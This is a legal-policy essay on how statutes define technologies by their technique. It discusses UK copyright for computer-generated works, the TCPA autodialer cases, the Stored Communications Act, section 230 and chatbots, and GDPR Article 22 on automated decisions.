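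These figures measure the opinions of people who chose to respond, many of them from the creative industries and some using template letters. However, about a third of respondents said how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41 per cent of those expected a negative effect. Many feared confusion and thought reform might be better.

The government relied more on the lack of evidence that anyone used the protection. It also argued that the economic case had disappeared. Computer-generated works could be difficult and costly to produce in the 1980s, but AI now makes them cheaply in large quantities. The database right, which dates from the 1990s, probably covers compilations of weather data. The United States and China have no such clause and attract more AI investment than Britain, but they differ from Britain in so many other ways that this proves little.

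The government therefore proposed removing the protection, but it set no date and said it would keep monitoring how people used it. Works people make with AI's help would keep their copyright, as would recordings and films, even if AI generated everything in them. A company could still stop others from copying its recording of an AI-generated song, but would lose protection for a wholly AI-generated picture or article.

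The government put off larger decisions. It no longer favoured letting developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but it wanted more evidence before choosing another policy. It also postponed deciding whether to legislate on disclosure of training data or create a right against digital imitations of a person's face or voice. Proskauer, a law firm, complains that the report does not specify who owns the output of autonomous agents, or software made mainly by typing a prompt.

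### What the clause could still do

Software is the best reason to keep section 9(3). British law treats a computer program as a literary work, so the clause can apply to code. If a company tells an AI agent in one sentence to build a booking system, and the agent writes all of it, the code may have no human author. Under the clause, the company can at least argue that it owns the copyright. Without it, the company would have to rely on secrecy and contracts, which give little protection against a stranger who innocently obtains a copy.

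Removing this protection would also make the boundary between assisted and wholly generated works matter more. At present, a wholly generated work may still have 50 years of protection. Afterwards it would have none, which would give owners a strong reason to exaggerate what a person contributed. Courts would have to examine prompts and drafts to establish the person's actual contribution.

Neither argument shows that people need copyright as an incentive to generate things they can already produce for almost nothing. Many creators also fear that a company could fill the market with protected pictures faster than any artist could draw. Some responses to the consultation therefore proposed a narrower right. *Submission* (2025), one of those responses, suggests rewriting section 9(3) to cover generative AI directly, arguing that it is more than a tool but not fully creative. Others wanted a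 right modelled on the one for sound recordings, or a term of between two and ten years. Such a right would not require originality, which would remove the contradiction in the present law. It would also be close to what the lobbyists asked for before 1988.

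## Devices defined by one technique: autodialers and digital audio recorders

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, the main American law on unwanted calls, defines an autodialer by one method it uses. An autodialer, which the Act calls an "automatic telephone dialing system", is equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial those numbers. Except in an emergency, nobody may use an autodialer to call a mobile phone, an emergency line or a hospital patient's room without the recipient's consent.

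In 1991 a telemarketer without a list of customers could buy a machine that generated telephone numbers. Some machines generated numbers at random, and others generated them in sequence, such as 555-0100 followed by 555-0101. Random dialling sometimes reached emergency lines. Sequential dialling could occupy all of a hospital's lines at once, because large organisations often had consecutive numbers. Owners of mobile phones and pagers also had to pay for some of the calls they received.

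Congress could have chosen broader words. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent Supporting Petitioner* (2020) counts at least 25 state laws of the time that covered automatic dialers whether or not they generated the numbers. Oklahoma's, for example, covered equipment that "stores telephone numbers to be called" or has a number generator. But most of these laws applied only if the machine could also play a recorded message. The federal Act separately restricted calls with "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever equipment placed them, so its definition of an autodialer did not need to cover those calls.

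### From made-up numbers to lists

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, initially read the definition narrowly. In 1992 it decided that the definition did not cover speed dialling, because the numbers "are not generated in a random or sequential fashion".

By 2003 telemarketers had found it much cheaper to call people from a list. They used predictive dialers, which work through stored numbers and time the calls so a salesperson is free when somebody answers. The FCC decided that these were autodialers too, because leaving them out would defeat the purpose of the Act. It repeated this view in 2008, 2012 and 2015. In the 2015 order it warned that on a narrow reading "little or no modern dialing equipment" would meet the definition.

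The 2015 order also interpreted "capacity" to include what a device could do after its owner added software, which brought in smartphones because anyone can download an app that dials automatically. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington set this part of the order aside. Dechert's *DC Circuit Rejects Key FCC Interpretations of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act* quotes the court's objection that the restrictions would "assume an eye-popping sweep". Under the FCC's interpretation, a person who sent friends a group text without asking them first could owe thousands of dollars. JD Supra explains that the FCC's approach made an uninvited call from a smartphone unlawful even if the caller never used the automatic features, so nearly every American was "a TCPA-violator-in-waiting". The Regulatory Review's *Federal Appeals Court Calls Off Agency’s Robocall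 Ruling* (2018) discusses the court's observation that Congress had been concerned with hundreds of thousands of telemarketers, not hundreds of millions of ordinary callers.

The ruling left no FCC interpretation in force, and appeals courts disagreed about what counted as an autodialer. The Ninth Circuit held later in 2018 that a device qualified if it stored numbers and dialled them automatically, and the Second and Sixth Circuits agreed in 2020. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits held that an autodialer must have a number generator. According to FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit case concerned a Chicago man to whom AT&T had sent five survey questions in Spanish, although he was not a customer and did not speak Spanish.

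### One comma and two verbs

Noah Duguid had a similar complaint about Facebook. It kept texting him that somebody had logged in to his account from a new device, but he had never had an account. Facebook suggested that his number had once belonged to a user who had asked for the alerts. Facebook had taken the number from a database rather than generating it at random.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) depended on whether "using a random or sequential number generator" applied to both "store" and "produce" or only to "produce". If it applied only to "produce", any equipment that stored numbers and dialled them was an autodialer, including Facebook's. All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Justice Sotomayor, writing for eight of them, gave three grammatical reasons for applying the phrase to both verbs. A phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole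 list. The two verbs share an object, "telephone numbers to be called", so it would be odd to apply the phrase to only one of them. And the comma before "using" suggests that the phrase applies to everything before it.

Duguid answered that a number generator doesn't store anything. Sense can override grammar in this way. For example, a recipe that tells a cook "to slice or toast the bread, using a grill" doesn't mean that the cook should slice it with the grill. But the government's lawyers had found patents showing that the phrase about a number generator could sensibly apply to both "store" and "produce". Some early machines generated a number and dialled it immediately, while others generated a list and saved it for later. The Sixth Circuit had objected that the second kind also "produced" its numbers, which would make "store" redundant. The Department of Justice conceded that there might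 be some redundancy, but thought this reading more natural than splitting the sentence as Duguid proposed.

Duguid's side also argued from the exception for people who consent to calls. A machine that makes up numbers can hardly pick out the people who have consented, so the exception seemed to imply that autodialers could use lists. This argument is weakened by the fact that the same exception applies to recorded messages, which callers often send to people who have consented.

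The Court also objected to the consequences of Duguid's reading, which "would capture virtually all modern cell phones" and could make their owners liable for speed dialling or automated replies to texts. Sotomayor compared this to using a chainsaw on problems for which Congress had chosen a scalpel. She could have limited the reading's reach by holding that an autodialer must work without human intervention, a test that courts had sometimes used. But according to Troutman Pepper (2021), the Court observed that every device needs some human intervention and declined to decide how much was too much.

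Finally, Duguid argued that number generators were a "senescent technology", so Facebook's reading would leave the ban with little to cover. The Court replied that this might be true but that it could not rewrite the Act to update it. The Constitutional Law Reporter (2021) quotes the Court as saying that Duguid's "quarrel is with Congress", which had not defined an autodialer "as malleably as he would have liked".

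The government had gone further, suggesting that the near-disappearance of number generators showed the Act had worked. That is only partly convincing. The ban must have discouraged random dialling to mobile phones, but telemarketers might have changed their equipment without any law. The FCC had found in 2003 that they preferred lists because lists were cheaper.

Justice Alito agreed with the result but objected to the weight the majority gave to a rule about lists. Shanor's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* quotes Alito's warning against turning interpretation into "a series of if-then computations". The majority had taken the rule from a book co-written by Bryan Garner, who was Duguid's lawyer.

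### What plaintiffs and states tried next

A footnote in the *Duguid* opinion gave plaintiffs another argument by suggesting that an autodialer might use a random number generator to choose the order in which it picked telephone numbers from an existing list. Many modern systems do something like this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, supported the argument in its Eleventh Circuit brief, *Evans v. Ocwen* (2022), contending that the Supreme Court had not required a machine to generate the telephone numbers themselves. In a later brief to the Second Circuit, EPIC (2024) added that a "random number generator", in the ordinary technical sense, can output any type of number.

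That describes computing correctly, but the courts rejected it as a reading of the Act. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that an autodialer must generate random or sequential telephone numbers, not just numbers that select entries from a list. The Second Circuit agreed in 2024 in *Soliman v. Subway*, a case about a promotional text message. Its opinion, reproduced by Hall Approved, calls the numbers that select list entries "coding numbers". If generating those had been enough, companies could have been liable for shuffling a list before calling it, which is unrelated to the harms that worried Congress in 1991.

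Right after the Supreme Court ruled, two Democrats in Congress, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo, promised a new law. ABC6's *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in text message dispute* quotes them as saying that if the justices' phones now rang non-stop, "they’ll only have themselves to blame". But the text in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* was still the same in May 2026.

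Florida acted within three months. It already restricted sales calls made with an automated system, and from July 2021 it required written consent and let recipients sue for $500 a call. The law applied to automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers, so it covered a company that chose its numbers by hand and dialled them by machine. Oklahoma passed a similar law in 2022. After many lawsuits, Florida changed "or" to "and" in 2023, so the law now covers only systems that do both. It also required people to reply "STOP" to unwanted texts and wait 15 days before they could sue over them.

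### The case for a narrow definition

The federal Act entitles a person to at least $500 for each unlawful call or text, and a judge can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. A company that sends a million unlawful texts could owe between $500 million and $1.5 billion, so it has a strong claim to know in advance whether its equipment counts as an autodialer. Under the 2015 order it often could not, because the FCC had given inconsistent answers about whether a device had to generate numbers itself. The court in *ACA International*, quoted in the National Law Review, said this left a "significant fog of uncertainty".

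After *Duguid*, an engineer can at least check whether a system has a number generator. The word "capacity" still causes some doubt, since a system may be able to generate numbers without ever doing so. In *Panzarella v. Navient* (2022), the Third Circuit avoided the problem by holding that callers break the law only if they use the equipment's autodialing features.

But a law can also limit liability outside its definition of the machine. Florida's law applies to sales calls, so someone who texts friends about a party is not liable under it, whatever the phone can do. Congress could also have set lower damages, or applied the ban only to businesses. The Department of Justice acknowledged that a narrow reading of the Act's other provisions could have protected smartphone owners. The threat to ordinary phone users is therefore a better argument against Duguid's reading of this Act than against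 broad definitions in general. Svoboda, Kenneally and Kolesa, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, think that both sides exaggerated the consequences of losing, and recommend a more adaptable statute.

### "Artificial or prerecorded voice"

The sentence of the Act that restricts autodialers also restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress did not define that phrase. In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on 8 February, confirmed that the phrase covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices".

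Under the ruling, callers may still use such voices on the same terms as other artificial voices, which for telemarketing usually means getting written consent first (*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*, 2024). Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) reports that the rule applies even if a live agent controls the voice to make it seem that a particular person is speaking.

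The words easily covered new technology because they do not depend on how a machine makes the sound. A voice assembled from recorded syllables and one produced by a neural network are both artificial in the ordinary sense, since no person is speaking. According to Kelley Drye's *FCC Declares TCPA Restrictions Apply to AI-Generated Calls*, the FCC considered whether a technology could simulate a human voice. Improvements in the technology therefore make it a clearer example of what the rule covers. Improvements had the opposite effect on autodialers, because better equipment no longer needed the one component that the definition required.

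Plaintiffs who could no longer call a texting system an autodialer argued that a text message was itself a "prerecorded voice", citing dictionaries that define "voice" as a means of expression. The Ninth Circuit in 2023 and the Second Circuit in *Soliman* rejected this argument because a voice has to be audible. A harder case would be a call-centre worker who speaks to a customer live while software changes the worker's accent, because a person chooses and speaks every word but the customer hears a voice produced by a computer.

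### How far courts follow the FCC

When the FCC issued its ruling on AI voices, many trial courts would have treated it as binding. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts exclusive power to decide whether FCC orders are valid, and requires challengers to file there within 60 days. Many judges had concluded that unless an appeals court overturned an order, they had to apply it in later lawsuits between private parties.

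The Supreme Court ended that practice in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about another machine that the 1991 Act defines by its technique. The Act bans unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine", which it defines as equipment that can turn paper documents into signals for a regular telephone line, or turn such signals into text or images on paper. McLaughlin sued the healthcare company McKesson over unwanted faxes on behalf of a large group of recipients. During the case, the FCC decided that online fax services, which deliver documents much as email does, were not fax machines. The trial judge thought he had to follow the FCC, and McLaughlin lost most of its case.

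The justices held, six to three, that a trial court must interpret the Act for itself while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the Court had ended the general rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *McLaughlin*, used the fair-notice argument, this time in favor of following the agency. She objected that companies could now rely on an FCC order for years and then find that a court disagreed with it.

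The FCC has treated text messages as calls since 2003, and in *Duguid* the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that this was right. After *McLaughlin*, judges were free to decide the question for themselves, and they soon disagreed. In July 2025 a federal judge in Illinois held that a text was not a "telephone call" under the part of the Act that lets people sue over breaches of the do-not-call rules. A judge in Oregon reached the opposite conclusion the same month.

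A court is less likely to reject the ruling on AI voices. If it looked only at the words of the Act, it would probably agree that a computer-generated voice is artificial. The FCC's extension of the rule to live agents has less support in the text, so a court could more easily reject it.

### The recorder that Congress described

A year after the telephone law, Congress defined another device narrowly in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Digital audio tape let people copy an album without loss of quality, and record companies feared that each copy would become the source of many more. The Act was a compromise between these companies and recorder makers. It required manufacturers to pay a royalty of 2 per cent of a recorder's price, usually capped at $8, and to build in a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. In return, the Act protected consumers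 from copyright lawsuits over their private, noncommercial recordings.

The Act applies to a "digital audio recording device", a consumer machine whose digital recording function is "designed or marketed for the primary purpose" of making digital copies of music recordings for private use. This excludes general-purpose computers, which people buy for many other reasons. The Act's definition of the thing copied also excludes them. A "digital musical recording" is an object, such as a compact disc, that contains "only sounds" and material incidental to them. An object that also holds unrelated computer programs does not qualify, so an ordinary computer's hard drive is not a digital musical recording, even if it stores many songs.

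In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that held roughly an hour of music as MP3 files. The Recording Industry Association of America sued because Diamond had neither paid royalties nor included the copying controls. In *RIAA v. Diamond* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device because it did not copy digital musical recordings. The Rio could receive music only from a computer's hard drive, which the court held was not a digital musical recording.

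The trial judge had worried that any manufacturer could escape the Act by passing the music through a computer first. The appeals court accepted that this might be true, but said the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". It also thought the result suited the Act's purpose of letting people copy music for their own use, since the Rio only let owners carry music they already had on a computer. On this view the definition worked as the compromise intended. But the parties had reached that compromise before most people could keep a music collection on a computer, and the exclusion soon became far more important than the rule.

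The narrow definition later helped the record companies. When they sued the file-sharing service Napster, Napster argued that the 1992 Act protected its users' copying. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2001 because the Act did not cover computers or their hard drives, so its protection for consumers did not apply to copying music onto them.

In 2020 the appeals court in Washington extended the exclusion to machines much closer to the ones Congress had in mind. Several carmakers and their suppliers had sold in-car systems that copied songs from a compact disc onto a built-in hard drive, without a separate computer. The court held that these copies were not digital musical recordings either, because the drives also contained programs, and that the companies therefore owed no royalties.

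## Definitions built on the computing services of the 1960s to 1990s

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 controls who can obtain messages and files from the companies that hold them. Its drafters defined two kinds of company that handled other people's data at the time and wrote a set of rules for each. This worked while the two businesses stayed separate. A webmail company now does both jobs, often for the same message, so courts have to decide which job it is doing and when.

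### Two businesses of 1986

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 covered email delivery, among other businesses. A service such as CompuServe stored messages on its computer until subscribers dialled in by modem to collect them. The Act calls such a service an "electronic communication service", meaning one that gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications".

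The other business was rented computing. A hospital or bank that lacked enough computing power could send records over a telephone line to a company that processed or stored them. The Act calls this a "remote computing service" and defines it as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system.

The strongest protection applies to messages that an electronic communication service holds in "electronic storage". The Act limits this term to "temporary, intermediate storage" that is part of transmitting a message, and storage "for purposes of backup protection". For the first 180 days, police need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain such a message. After that, or if the message is with a remote computing service, the Act lets them use a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard of proof. They must then notify the customer,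 but they can often delay the notice.

The 180-day limit made some sense when storage was expensive and few people left mail on an operator's computer for six months. The House committee that examined the bill compared older messages to business records held by somebody else. In 1976, the Supreme Court had ruled that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records.

### What happens to one message

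Suppose a landlord emails a tenant on 1 March 2026, and the tenant uses webmail. Until she opens the message, it is waiting for delivery, so it is in electronic storage and police need a warrant to obtain it. If she leaves it unopened, the warrant requirement ends after 28 August.

If the recipient opens the email on 2 March and leaves it in her inbox, its legal status is disputed. The Justice Department's traditional view was that delivery is then complete and her email provider is only storing a file for her, as a remote computing service would. On that view, the warrant requirement ends on the message's second day because she read it. But if the stored copy counts as a backup, it remains in electronic storage and the requirement lasts until the end of August.

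| The message | What the Act requires for the first 180 days | What it requires afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened | Warrant | Subpoena or lower-standard court order |
| Opened, on the Justice Department's traditional view | Subpoena or lower-standard court order | Subpoena or lower-standard court order |
| Opened, if the stored copy is a backup | Warrant | Subpoena or lower-standard court order |

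The backup argument succeeded in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004). During a business lawsuit, a lawyer had subpoenaed the opposing company's internet provider for every email that anyone at the company had sent or received. The provider handed over a sample of 339 messages, many of them personal or legally privileged, and the company's employees sued under the Act. The Ninth Circuit held that the provider's copies were backups even after delivery, because customers might need to download a message again if they lost it.

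That reasoning suited people who downloaded their mail to a desktop computer. But the tenant may have no other copy, and the court observed in the same opinion that messages are not backups if a remote computing service is the only place the user keeps them. A federal trial judge in Illinois relied on that observation in 2009 to let prosecutors obtain opened Hotmail messages with a subpoena. Ten years later, in *Hately v. Watts*, the Fourth Circuit held that opened webmail was still in electronic storage. So the Act's protection of the tenant's message could depend on which court heard the case.

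### The constitution overtakes part of the scheme

Steven Warshak ran a company that sold herbal supplements, and federal agents investigated it for fraud. They used a subpoena and a court order that required less evidence than a warrant to obtain about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider. He did not learn of this until about a year later.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that government agents violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, by obtaining Warshak's emails without a warrant. It compared an email provider to a post office, where agents need a warrant to open a sealed letter. The court found the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain the contents of emails without a warrant. It still allowed the emails as evidence against Warshak because the agents had relied on the Act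 in good faith.

Under the court's reasoning, every entry in the table should be "warrant", regardless of how old the message is or whether the tenant has opened it. The ruling bound courts in only four states, but large providers began to demand warrants across the country. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled reason for the 180-day distinction. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to remove it, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

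*Warshak* limits only what the government can demand. The Fourth Amendment does not stop a company from giving a message to a private person or volunteering it to the police. The tenant still depends on the Act, and therefore on its definitions, for protection against those disclosures.

### A company that reads what it stores

California charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel and attempting to murder another man. His lawyers wanted two years of Samuel's posts and messages from Snap and Meta, hoping to show that Samuel had been violent, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The companies said the Stored Communications Act prohibited disclosure. The Act lets police obtain messages with a warrant but contains no express exception for a defendant's subpoena.

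In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did not protect the messages. The state's Supreme Court had left open in 2020 whether the business models of social media companies exclude them from the Act. The Court of Appeal decided that they do, because of the companies' "ability to access and use their customers' information".

The Act's text supports this ruling for remote computing services. It protects customers' content only if the company holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to access it for other services. A company processing a hospital's bills in 1986 had little reason to use them for anything else, but a social media company may use its customers' content to target advertising.

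The ruling is weaker on electronic communication services. The court reasoned that the companies were not storing messages for backup because they kept them for their own business purposes. But the definition of electronic storage does not include the word "solely", which Congress used in the rules for remote computing services. The digital rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Center for Democracy and Technology argued in a letter supporting review (EFF and CDT (2024)) that Meta and Snap provide electronic communication services and store messages at least partly for backup. Snap likewise told the state's Supreme Court that using a message's contents for another purpose as well does not allow it to disclose a message in electronic storage, and that the ruling conflicted with Ninth and Fourth Circuit decisions.

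If the ruling stands, the tenant's privacy could depend on her email provider's terms of service. The Act would not stop a provider that could use her messages for advertising from giving them to her landlord. A separate California law restricts searches by state and local authorities, but the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argues that it would not protect people adequately. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Privacy law amicus brief to California Supreme Court*, describes the ruling as contrary to four decades of case law. The scholars who joined her brief include Paul Ohm, who had criticised technology-neutral surveillance statutes.

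Meta similarly claimed that courts had "uniformly" read the Act to prohibit such disclosures, which overstates how decisive the precedents are. The Court of Appeal described the business-model argument as new, so the many earlier cases in which courts did not consider it are only limited evidence against it.

The strongest reason for wanting Pina to win is that prosecutors can get a warrant for messages that help their case, while a defendant may be unable to get messages that help his. David Ayon-Urbano is charged with murder in Oregon for shooting a 16-year-old when he was a teenager himself, and says he acted in self-defence. His lawyers asked Meta for Instagram data belonging to the dead boy and a witness. Brynelson (2026), in *A shooting in Oregon could reshape social media privacy*, reports that detectives had not searched the dead boy's phone and that the witness's phone yielded almost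 nothing. Meta's lawyer compared its servers to a locked box containing a diary, and said that the defence should pursue the diary's owner. A Washington appeals court upheld Facebook's refusal to disclose a witness's records in another murder case in 2019.

Defence lawyers' organisations argued in NACDL's *Oregon v Ayon-Urbano* that courts had misinterpreted the Act. But in *State of Oregon v. David Ayon-Urbano*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court declined to settle the dispute before trial. Meta had promised to preserve the records until the case and any appeals were over, so the defendant could raise the point again. The judges also noted that the trial court had not considered whether both sides' assumptions about what the Act prohibits were correct.

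The California Supreme Court agreed to review the *Snap* ruling in September 2024, and the parties had finished their written arguments by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The case was still on the California Supreme Court's (2026) list of pending cases for 31 July. Under the state's court rules, the Court of Appeal's decision does not bind trial judges in the meantime. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, criticise the decision and urge Congress to update the Act for modern services. Even if the companies win, judges will still have to classify them using categories based on the businesses of 1986.

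### One broad category in section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, passed ten years after the Stored Communications Act, does not divide online services in this way. It prevents courts from treating a provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Congress passed it because it did not want to punish services for moderating. In 1995 a New York judge had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards. CompuServe had escaped liability in an earlier case because it did not review what it carried.

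The definition of an interactive computer service includes any information service or system that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". It does not require a bulletin board or a dial-up connection. Courts have applied it to search engines, online shops and social networks without Congress having to amend it. A chatbot on a company's servers easily fits this wording.

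The dispute over generative AI is about another definition in the same section, "information content provider", which means anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Section 230 protects a service from claims over other people's information, but a service that helped to create the information is also a content provider and can be liable for it. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that a flatmate-finding website lost its protection for questions it required users to answer about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful.

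Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local builder, and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction. Neither the user nor the people who wrote the training data made that accusation. The words "in whole or in part" in section 230 make it hard for the chatbot's developer to argue that it had no responsibility for creating the accusation. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

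Developers can reply that a model derives its answers from information that others provided. Section 230 also covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise and translate it, so Congress expected some services to do more than pass on text unchanged. This argument is strongest when a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper article that is itself defamatory. The accusation came from the newspaper, even though the chatbot worded the summary, so a court using the Ninth Circuit's test could reasonably protect the developer. The argument is weak for the invented conviction, because the model produced the only unlawful part of the answer.

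Courts already disagree about whether section 230 protects services that only select or rank other people's content. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so section 230 did not protect it from a claim over a dangerous video it had recommended to a ten-year-old who then died. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that section 230 did protect Facebook's ranking of posts. A court that followed the Third Circuit would have little reason to apply section 230 to a chatbot's original sentences. The Fourth Circuit's decision gives chatbot developers limited help, because other people had written the posts that Facebook ranked.

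Two rulings on generative AI in May 2025 left open how section 230 applies to it, because neither judge based the decision on that section. A Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement that somebody had accused him of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned about errors and the journalist who saw the statement had not believed it. A federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself.

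Developers may also have to wait longer for an appeals court to answer. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in litigation over social media addiction. The court said that section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. An AI developer that lost a section 230 argument before trial in that circuit would probably have to go through trial before it could appeal.

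### Buying computers for the government

The Brooks Act, an earlier American law, shows that a definition can outlast the system it served. In 1965 computers were large and expensive, and federal agencies often bought them separately. The act put the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, in charge of buying and leasing "automatic data processing equipment". Congress did not define the phrase at first, but the phrase suited the mainframes of the day well enough.

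By the 1980s computers and telecommunications networks were merging, and agencies increasingly bought computing as a service. In 1986 Congress defined "automatic data processing equipment" as equipment used in the "automatic acquisition, storage, manipulation, management, movement, control, display, switching, interchange, transmission, or reception" of data or information. The definition also covered software and support services, as well as a contractor's own equipment if the work made "significant use" of it, so a law about buying machines could now apply to a contract for processing insurance claims.

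Agencies complained that central approval was slow, and computers could be out of date by the time they arrived. In 1996 Congress repealed the Brooks Act's purchasing rules and gave agencies more control over their own purchases. The new law, later called the Clinger-Cohen Act, replaced "automatic data processing equipment" with "information technology", but it kept the 1986 list of functions almost word for word. It narrowed the definition mostly in minor ways, such as by excluding equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally while doing other work for the government.

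## Automated decisions and electronic agents

Laws on automated decisions and automated contracts mostly define their subject by how little a person takes part in it, whereas most of the laws described so far define a machine, a program or a service. European data protection law gives people a right concerning decisions "based solely on automated processing", and American contract law recognises programs that act "without review or action by an individual".

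This wording has lasted because it doesn't depend on how the machine works. A credit-scoring formula from the 1970s and a language model that reads job applications can both reach a result that nobody checks, so legislatures have not had to amend the wording as the technology changed. But the company that uses the machine also decides how much its employees do. If a law applies only when no person takes part, the company can easily avoid it by having an employee click "approve".

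### "Solely"

The European wording comes from France's data protection law of January 1978, which followed a public outcry over a government plan to link people's files across departments. Under Article 2, no court could use an automated profile of a person as a basis for a decision that involved judging that person's behaviour. Public authorities and private companies could use a profile in such decisions, as long as it was not the only basis (*seul fondement*).

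The weaker rule, for authorities and companies, became the European one. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The drafters therefore knew that people might defer to machines, but limiting the right to decisions based "solely" on automated processing did not address that risk.

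Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive in 2018, keeps the word "solely". It no longer requires the processing to evaluate the person, and mentions profiling only as an example. It allows a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

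### When a credit score is the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted each factor, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

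If only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 offered the applicant very little. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken SCHUFA's view in 2014 under the earlier law, treating a score as preparation for a decision if a person at the bank still had to make that decision.

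In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) divided Article 22 of the GDPR into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the judges thought the word broad enough to cover calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that where a score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself the decision.

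This puts the decision before any bank employee gets involved, so the employee's later approval cannot make it less automated. The judges spent little time on the word "solely" and treated that condition as met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. Their main concern was that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

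The ruling makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 60, while another also looks at income and savings and often lends to people with low scores. A score of 55 would be a decision when SCHUFA sent it to the first bank, but perhaps not when SCHUFA sent it to the second. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong enough. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered scores important but not usually decisive on their own, which a rejected borrower would find hard to check.

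It is less clear how far the reasoning extends beyond scores. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk model helped select the claims that officials would examine, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Families fell into debt and poverty, and the article *When is a decision automated* recounts that more than a thousand children ended up in care. Officials had reviewed the claims, so Article 22 would not have applied on a literal reading of "solely". Parents could now argue that the model's selection played the determining role. But the selection only started an investigation, so it had less effect on the outcome than a score that nearly always leads a lender to refuse a loan.

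### The reviewer who only approves

When one company both runs the software and employs the reviewer, the CJEU's approach helps only if a court looks at what the reviewer did. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud after its software flagged them. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that these decisions were not solely automated, because members of Uber's risk team had to agree on them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2023 because Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge or what they had considered. The court thought their part was little more than symbolic.

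European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a real review requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* summarises more detailed criteria that Spain's authority has since produced. The reviewer must understand the system's limitations, be free from pressure not to question it, and have the necessary information in time to use it. Even a senior employee would not meet the last requirement with only 30 seconds for each file.

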